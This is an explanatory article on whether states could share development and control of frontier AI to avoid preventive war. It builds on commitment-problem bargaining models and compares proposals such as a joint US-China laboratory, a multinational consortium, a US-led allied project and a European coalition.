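# Joint development and shared control of frontier AI as a commitment mechanism

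## Why states might share control of advanced AI

Joint development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is a proposal for several states to build these systems together and share control of them. Supporters mostly have future systems in mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human cognitive work, and superintelligence, which would be far better at it than the best humans. They worry that a state that gets such a system well before its rivals could become strong enough to dictate terms to them, and that rivals who see this coming may attack while they still can. They think sharing the system would remove the reason to attack.

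Researchers disagree about who the partners should be and whether any arrangement could make a powerful member keep its commitments. Some prefer separate national programmes. The reasoning behind all these positions comes from a theory of war unrelated to AI.

### The commitment problem

Suppose two states have a dispute, and one of them is about to gain greatly from AI. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some peaceful division that would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight even when their leaders are rational. One of the answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have reason to break it.

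A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, and a declining state would like to accept. But both know that the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war now rather than fight or bargain later from a weaker position.

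None of this requires malice or error. In Fearon's model, the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and agree on who would win a war. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even though it does not expect to be invaded.

Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy that Austria would have had to accept. Fearon treats this as a partial explanation of the war, in which the fear of decline combined with other causes to make Berlin more willing to risk fighting.

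Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, including wars over strategic territory and wars in which striking first is an advantage. In each, two parties divide a flow of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits. Bargaining breaks down when the balance of power is about to shift by more than the amount that fighting would destroy.

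### A worked example

Suppose the two states are dividing a prize that yields 1 in every period. Each values a payoff one period away at nine-tenths of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 1, and the winner takes the stream permanently. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

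Next period the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 and stays there. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so the rising state could demand the entire prize from that point on. To prevent an attack now, the rising state can offer at most all of this period's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the declining state, while war now is worth 4, so it attacks. War gives each state 4, less than the 5 each would have received from an even split for ever.

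Peace is possible only if the declining state's later chance of winning, q, is at least about 0.43. War next period is worth 10q − 1 to that state, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1), which must be at least 4, the value of war now. Fearon's general condition gives the same figure. War follows when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is the declining state's cost of war, and p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning before and after the shift. The example meets this condition, since the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

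War occurs even if the declining state's chance of winning would fall only from 0.50 to 0.42, which seems a surprisingly small drop. This is because Fearon's version assumes that the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell gives the savings to the declining state instead. After the shift, the rising state could get 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 by fighting and will never settle for less, which leaves 2 for the declining state. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, less than the 4 it could get by fighting now. War therefore occurs in this version too, but the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall to about 0.23 to cause it.

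| Declining state's chance after the shift | Most that waiting can be worth if the rising state sets the terms | Most that waiting can be worth if the declining state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Fighting now is worth 4 in every case. Below 0.23, better bargaining terms for the declining state cannot prevent war, and above 0.43, peace survives even if the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can. By Powell's own condition, war follows when the power shift exceeds the bargaining surplus. The power shift, measured by what the rising state can get by fighting, is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2. The bargaining surplus, the whole stream less what each side could get by fighting today, is 10 − (4 + 4) = 2, so the condition for war is met.

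The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes five periods, passing through 0.44, 0.37, 0.29 and 0.20, the declining state never does better by attacking, even on the harsher assumption about bargaining. At each step the rising state can give up enough of the current prize to make up for the next small loss. The incentive to attack therefore depends a good deal on whether AI shifts power gradually or in a jump. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes one route to a jump, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round.

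The example assumes that there are only two states, that they care about average outcomes and not about risk as such, that no outside power can enforce a deal, and that war settles the matter permanently. It also assumes that both sides know all the numbers, which is especially doubtful for AI. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different views of the balance. Miscalculation is therefore a second source of war.

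The assumed cost of war probably matters most. If war cost the declining state more than 4 (two-fifths of everything at stake), it would accept even the fall to 0.1. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless research. They also doubt that an attack could eliminate an AI programme. But they do not rule out war, since the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might look like a comparable threat. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, finds a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

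### Why a promise is not enough

In the example, the rising state can avoid war only by handing over this period's prize and promising the declining state about a third of the later stream. That third will be worth 3.33 after the shift, but the rising state can then take it back and the declining state will not fight. The promise will hold only if the rising state would lose more than 3.33 by breaking it, for example through lost trade or a ruined reputation.

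Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could make such a promise about AI. One of the two obstacles they name is the "power shift problem." The penalties that deter a government today may look trivial to it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive state could keep its word until it had the advantage, then break it. Reputation is weak protection because states normally punish broken promises in later dealings, and a dominated state may have no later chance to do so. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the United States seemed to gain by it.

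The other obstacle is the "type shift problem". Even a rival who believes that today's leaders are sincere has to consider who will hold office later and how overwhelming power could change people's aims. Fearon's model leaves this problem out because it assumes that motives never change. In practice they can, which weakens the promise further.

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that promises could help. Analysts dispute whether AI could give any state a decisive and lasting advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, and a rival may also doubt that the United States would gain such an advantage first or want to abuse it. A rival with these doubts needs less reassurance, so a partial commitment might be enough to keep it from attacking. Reassurance is hardest to provide, and matters most, when the rival is sure that the advantage is coming.

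### Cancelling the fall

The other approach is to keep the declining state's chance of winning a war from dropping, so that no promise is needed. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. He suggested that European diplomacy once worked this way, when states that gained territory were expected to allow others a compensating gain.

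Chadefaux (2011) proved this point formally in *Bargaining over power*. In the model, each offer divides both the prize and the resources that determine who would win a war. When states can bargain over both, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. One historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five naval powers limited their fleets while the United States was building a navy "second to none". The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux also cites the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which pooled two industries essential to war.

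Joint control of frontier AI would be a transfer of this kind. In the example, it would aim to keep the declining state's chance at 0.5, or at least above the threshold. The rising state could also gain, since war leaves it with 4, while a peace that gives the declining state just enough not to fight leaves it with 6. But it gains only if the alternative is war. A rising state that thinks its rival is bluffing, or will stay cautious about nuclear war, sees sharing as a loss. Much of the disagreement about joint projects is over whether the alternative is war.

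Chadefaux's proof also has conditions, and AI meets them poorly. States must be able to trade the sources of power, but skill, experience and knowledge are hard to give up. The odds of victory must also change smoothly. When they jump, as with a first nuclear weapon, the rising state may have to choose between conceding too little to prevent war and conceding so much that it becomes the vulnerable one. Finally, resources in the basic model are useful only for war. When an asset brings both wealth and power, as advanced AI would, a state that gives it up loses both, and bargaining can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

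### What states could share

"Sharing AI" can mean several things, and a few terms help distinguish them. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge set of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on vast amounts of data, or on scored tasks, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the results. Running a trained model means giving it a question or task and having computers calculate the response. Many copies can run at once. Both training and running need compute, the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculations. Rendall and colleagues describe the past decade or more of progress as converting ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

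A model's weights are a file that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. Data centres are large buildings full of scarce chips, and each stands on some state's territory.

States could share four things:

- Knowledge and development work, where scientists from each member help to build the system and learn how the others do it.
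- Legal ownership, where a treaty or a jointly owned company gives each member a title to the system and perhaps a share of the income.
- Physical custody, which concerns who can actually get at the weights and the machines. Under joint custody no member can use or copy the weights, or run the data centres, without others.
- Decision rights, meaning the rules on who may decide what, including votes and vetoes.

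A proposal may share ownership, physical control, decision rights or technical knowledge without sharing all four. Twenty governments could own equal parts of a company whose chips are all in one country, guarded by that country's police. A treaty could give each member a veto over new uses of a system that only one member's engineers understand. Two rivals could exchange all their research while each keeps its own model weights under its own guard.

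These differences matter because the odds in the example depend on what each side would hold if the agreement broke down. Ownership and votes are themselves promises, so if one member can seize the machines and ignore the treaty, the other's chance of winning falls just as it would have without a joint project. Shared knowledge is more likely to survive a breakdown, since scientists who have learned to train a frontier model can go home and do it again, though they still need chips and their knowledge goes out of date. Joint custody affects the odds most directly, because no member could use the system alone. It also requires the largest concession from members, who would have to give up sole control of something they may regard as essential to their security.

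### Who builds frontier AI now

As of December 2026, companies build frontier AI, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies, more than the government, seem to have both the strongest motive and the ability to develop powerful AI. The American government buys from them. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A joint project between governments would therefore have to start by bringing in companies that the governments do not own. Rival states may not distinguish much between a company and its government. When the company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

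The leading American and Chinese AI models are close by one measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese competitor in March 2026, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. That figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences among their answers, so it is weak evidence of military value or of the capabilities of unreleased systems. The gap in chips looks wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, said in November that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind".

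No joint project between rivals exists, but the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers how AI is used but does nothing to even out what each side will be able to do, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted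 China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

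## The case for rivals building AI together

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the American and Chinese governments, which have agreed to talk about AI, go further and run the world's best AI laboratory together. They too start from the danger of preventive war. They argue that both countries would be safer if they obtained dominant AI at the same time, because this would preserve the present balance of power.

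### Why not disarm, or simply promise to share

Nuclear arms control offers one model for such a deal. Goldstein and Salib cite the New START treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to limits that included halving their strategic missile launchers. Giving up missiles frees money for food, housing or schools, but giving up frontier AI would also mean losing civilian benefits, because the same model that helps an army can speed up science, cure diseases and create wealth. Goldstein and Salib expect the civilian uses to matter more than the military ones, so they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter".

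This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI altogether. It is weaker against partial limits, since states could still build narrow systems for particular jobs, such as reading medical scans. How much they would lose depends on how many of AI's benefits require a general system.

Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing because AI models, unlike missiles, cost almost nothing to copy, and one country's use of a model does not limit another's. If the United States built a better model, it could send China a copy and keep its own, and China would catch up at once. As long as the leader always shared, neither side could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best model.

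Because a model can be copied at almost no cost, a state that gives away a copy can still use the model to get rich. This partly answers Chadefaux's worry about assets that bring both wealth and power. But the state does lose its lead, and a government that relies on that lead for protection will see sharing as a loss. An article in Just Security about distillation shows how far some American thinking is from Goldstein and Salib's proposal that Washington share the whole model. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" for less than training from scratch would cost. In campaigns that came to light in February 2026, developers used fraudulent accounts to extract the outputs of frontier models. The article treats keeping capabilities copied this way out of Chinese military and intelligence systems as a national security interest of the United States.

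Even if both governments wanted to share, they would face the commitment problem again. Neither could rely on the other's promise, because either could secretly develop a better model and send its rival an inferior version.

### The joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib's solution is for the two countries to build their best models in the same place. As long as the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other, each country knows that it has access to the best AI there is. They give the laboratory four main features:

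- It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American and a leading Chinese company. Their example is OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Ideas would leak between researchers from the two countries, as they do at Silicon Valley parties, but here the leaks would be welcome.
- Both governments would channel their AI investments into it, so that it could quickly gather the world's largest stock of compute.
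- It would train one base model and then adjust it, by further training called fine-tuning, into an American and a Chinese version suited to each country's politics and values.
- The two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally.

The equal split is perhaps the most ambitious feature, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, but the plan needs it because sharing the model alone would not make the two countries equally strong. A country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. American policy currently works against an equal split. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia product.

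Each country would have its own version of the system and about half the compute for running it, whereas under joint custody neither could use the system alone. If the partnership collapsed, both would probably still have a recent model and scientists who knew how to build the next one, so neither side's chance of winning a war would fall much at first. Over time, those chances would depend heavily on who held the computers used for training. Goldstein and Salib do not say where these would be, or how the partners would settle disputes.

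Some of the scientific contacts already exist. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), and China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017. But most AI safety research comes from Americans working without foreign co-authors. Co-writing an academic paper is also much easier to arrange than pooling two companies' trade secrets.

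The best time for such a merger may be when the two countries are nearly level, because the leading country then gives up the least. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, made their earlier case for collaboration after DeepSeek released r1, which matched recent American models at reasoning.

### Whether the laboratory could stay the best

The main objection is that the laboratory stays the best only if its members do not keep their best work at home. An outsider has to match everything the laboratory has done, but a member starts with the laboratory's latest model and whatever its own scientists have learned there. A member running a parallel project, its own AI programme beside the joint one, would need only a modest improvement to pull ahead. It could then keep the better model secret, which is the same problem that made a simple promise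 to share worthless.

Two of the laboratory's own features could make this easier. Many of the chips that run models can also train them, so a government could claim that a data centre was serving hospitals while using it to improve a military model. Each country is also supposed to have its own version, so some differences between the two versions would be normal, which could help hide a forbidden one.

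The best defence available to Goldstein and Salib is that the joint laboratory would leave national projects short of money and researchers, if both governments put their AI money into it and the best researchers go there for the pay and the machines. This still depends on each government keeping a promise to commit its resources, but that promise may be easier to check than a promise to share its best model. A country that receives a model cannot tell whether its partner has a better one, but it can notice if promised chips have not arrived or well-known researchers have stayed at home.

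The laboratory also doesn't have to prevent every parallel project. In the worked example above, the declining state stayed at peace as long as its chance of winning did not fall too far, so it could tolerate a small secret lead. But the faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given head start creates. If some measure of AI capability doubles every two years, a secret project three months ahead of the laboratory is about 9 percent ahead on that measure. If it doubles every month, the project is ahead by a factor of eight. The laboratory would therefore offer its members the least protection during an intelligence explosion, when they would need it most.

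A private company could also overtake the laboratory, even if neither government cheated. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes American AI as driven largely by private investment and Chinese AI as driven by state planning. The American government might therefore find it harder than the Chinese government to steer its country's effort into one laboratory. If an American company outside the merger took the lead, China would reasonably wonder whether the American government could use the company's models.

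### A single permitted developer

In an older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it, with membership open to all other countries. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority.

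The ban would apply to any training run that used more than a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to block such runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also monitor the supply of advanced chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that compute may become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. They propose lowering the limit over time, though each reduction would bring more companies and machines under the ban and make it harder to enforce.

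The Consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs it could prove safe. It would build stronger systems only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait. Its scientists would work at a highly secure site in a neutral place, cut off from the internet, and would have to agree not to do similar work after leaving.

Hausenloy and colleagues also argue from the fact that copying costs nothing, but they apply it mainly to what the AI discovers. A new medical treatment, for instance, could go to every member at little or no extra cost. They concede that broad membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust the few with access, which a state that feared domination would have little reason to do.

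OpenSeek has to stay ahead of its competitors, while the Consortium has to enforce a ban on everyone else. A company slightly behind OpenSeek would not harm it, but the same company might be breaking the Consortium's ban. As long as the ban held, the Consortium could pause for a year if its models seemed unsafe, whereas OpenSeek could not safely pause with a competitor close behind. The more cautiously the Consortium moved, though, the more easily a secret project could overtake it.

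The problem of parallel projects also pushes the joint laboratory towards a ban. If the United States and China agreed to close their other frontier programmes, OpenSeek would face less risk from its own members. But each country would then have to check that the other had closed its programmes, which would require much of the inspection that the Consortium needs.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would accept a ban or what laws would enforce it, although they imagine that bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty. Their historical examples do not settle these questions. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but those chemicals gave no country military power, and industry had substitutes for them. They also cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first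 atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but Soviet spies worked inside it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points to looser cooperation with China, based on safety standards, verification and controls on compute. This would also require inspection, but the countries could keep separate laboratories.

### "CERN for AI"

People often call joint development a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's members pooled their money to build machines too expensive for any of them to build alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison is useful, because frontier AI also has very high fixed costs. Goldstein and Salib similarly say that AI may eventually need governments as investors even without a joint laboratory.

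But cost is an easier problem than distrust between rivals. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, and its members had no reason to fear that one of them would use a discovery to dominate the rest. Its success is therefore weak evidence that rivals could share a source of military power. The slogan also doesn't specify whether others may build the same thing, so it could describe either OpenSeek or the Consortium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* rejects a joint project between the United States and China as "neither feasible nor desirable", and prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies.

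### What the two governments are discussing

Some Chinese scholars want more cooperation with the United States, but of a more modest kind. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian calls for expert talks, better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Sun Chenghao warns against rushing into technical cooperation on military matters, where verification is difficult and trust is low. Sun also says cooperation should not create a "G2", in which the two powers run world affairs. Other countries might well see a joint laboratory as a G2.

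The official talks began in Geneva in May 2024, as Sun recounts. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue on AI, and the two sides held its first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed that month to open a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

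Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). A few days later, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026).

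Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. The measures discussed so far could make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but they do not include sharing models or compute. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The American government could accept Goldstein and Salib's proposal only if it decided that it was safer without that lead.

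## The case for a coalition of allies with checks on its leader

A coalition of allies would require much less of the United States than a joint laboratory with China. It could keep its lead over China while sharing some control with governments it already trusts. Perhaps the most detailed plan of this kind is the philosopher Will MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

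MacAskill wants one project to have a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, because such control could lead to a world dictatorship. His model is Intelsat, a US-led organisation of governments that built a global satellite network.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The project would have nine founders. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join later. Other countries, including China, could become non-founding members, as could very large companies.

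The founders would divide the ownership in advance:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members, would share 10%. Half of this would go to countries equally and half according to population.
- The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding members, including companies and individuals.

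Profits and votes would be allocated by ownership share, but only countries could vote. A country would need to supply more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board. The eight smaller founders would each supply just under 2% on average, so one with a small economy, such as New Zealand, could end up without a seat.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the project's approval. Inspectors would also check that an approved model could not do much to automate AI research.

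The United States would need a reason to join, so MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a bloc first and then bargain with it. They could offer money, researchers and first claim on scarce chips and chipmaking machines. American engineers who dislike working for a national government project might also be happier in an international one. If these incentives failed, the allies could threaten to withhold the machines or sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets to it, or build a rival system. Some countries could even threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

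Many of these threats look far-fetched, as MacAskill admits. He thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He also argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happened. But this only partly favors the plan, because the plan is easy for the United States to accept to the extent that it does little to limit US power.

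### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what limits to place on the AI's values, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, how to enforce the rules and whether to amend the treaty.

Shares owned by companies carry no votes, so the more of the 23% that companies buy, the larger the American share of the vote. MacAskill does not calculate this effect.

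| Who holds the 23% | Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Extra shares the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If companies bought everything on offer, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes and could make major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before any of the 23% was sold, unless unsold shares counted towards the total. Other countries would have to buy more than one percentage point of the project to bring the American share below two thirds. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If that means countries in good standing that are not members have no votes, the United States would reach two thirds once companies held 12 of the 23 points.

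As another safeguard, the main text of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Any four founders could therefore block a decision, even if they owned only 7.5% of the project between them. But the voting clause in the draft treaty omits this requirement and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill wrote the draft as a plain-English sketch and expects many details to be wrong. In a real treaty the omission would be serious, because the allies' power to block decisions would depend on share sales, and an American government with two thirds of the votes could rewrite the treaty.

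Even under the stricter rule, nothing passes without the American 52%, so the allies could block a deployment but could not order the United States to do anything. Enforcement is also a major decision, so if the United States secretly trained its own model, it could vote down the penalty unless the treaty barred it from voting on its own case.

MacAskill therefore adds physical checks, with kill switches in the data centres and encrypted weights split among the founders. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a version of the note with fuller footnotes, he concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He also says he has become less sure that an international project is desirable at all.

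### Allies without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a looser arrangement, a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading Western companies. Belfield thinks any voting system would risk gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Washington would make the decisions and the others would mostly receive notice or give advice. These partners could agree terms before joining, complain later and leave if unhappy. The F-35 fighter programme works somewhat like this, with partners in tiers that depend partly on how much they pay.

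The partnership would begin with one pilot training run and grow if that went well. It would gradually absorb private frontier projects by getting first claim on the newest chips, without a legal ban on competitors. Belfield uses judgement rather than measurement to rank the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility.

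Allies could restrain the United States by threatening to leave, but only while it still needed something from them. A country that makes chipmaking equipment can slow the next training run by withdrawing, but the computers would probably be in the United States, and the trained model would stay there. The threat would therefore be strongest early on and could become much weaker once the project had built AGI. Allies would at least still formally hold a veto like the one in MacAskill's main text.

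### Shares without government control

Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving companies in charge in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. People, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which would operate under the host government's rules. Strategic rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. If the United States were the host, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders out. Putting some data centres abroad would make seizure harder, and wealthy American shareholders would have a reason to oppose it.

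This arrangement could start faster than a treaty organisation, because company law already exists and private investors would supply much of the money. It would also spread ownership more widely than an American state project. Bostrom compares the two on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and a project belonging equally to all Americans would score 0.96.

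But owning shares in a company may bring little control over it. In one version of the plan, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers of votes per share only as an illustration, and would prefer to spread votes widely as well. The host government could still overrule every shareholder by blocking a product or its export.

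Bostrom accepts that China might fear such restrictions and keep its own programme even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect its property. He claims only that investment might make rivals a little less eager to race. This seems about right, since dividends give a country some reason to want the company to succeed but don't give it a model it can use in a crisis.

### A coalition without the United States

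American allies recently saw how quickly Washington can cut off their access to advanced AI (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It later lifted the order.

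In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) had already called on such countries to build frontier AI together without the United States or China. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have real AI talent and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can rely on foreign systems and risk being cut off or given worse terms, or it can avoid them and fall behind economically and militarily. They argue that pooling computers, researchers and data would let these countries avoid this choice.

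The bridge powers start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They think clever research could make up for some of this gap, and point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes a French scientist who has spent a whole career in California. The plan also depends on American chips, so the US government could slow or stop it.

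The blueprint proposes quick decisions under the oversight of member states but sets no voting rule. The coalition's members might have less need for a rule that restrains a single leader, because none of them would start with an advantage close to America's. Belfield regards a coalition without the United States as a distant second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. It could still be useful as a threat, because the more plausible it looked, the better the terms allies could get from Washington in a project like MacAskill's.

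### What governments have begun

European governments have started something like the blueprint on a small scale. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years.

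EFAI will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2027 would cost $2.8 billion, and the computers for it $10.8 billion. The comparison is rough because some of EFAI's support comes as public computing time, but the laboratory will need far more money to compete at the frontier. More computers may follow. The blueprint counted on five European "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But the EU opened its call for seven of them only in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so 2027 now looks optimistic.

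In other efforts, countries cooperate without building frontier AI together. In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up a defence centre to share good practice and anticipate advances in AI (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

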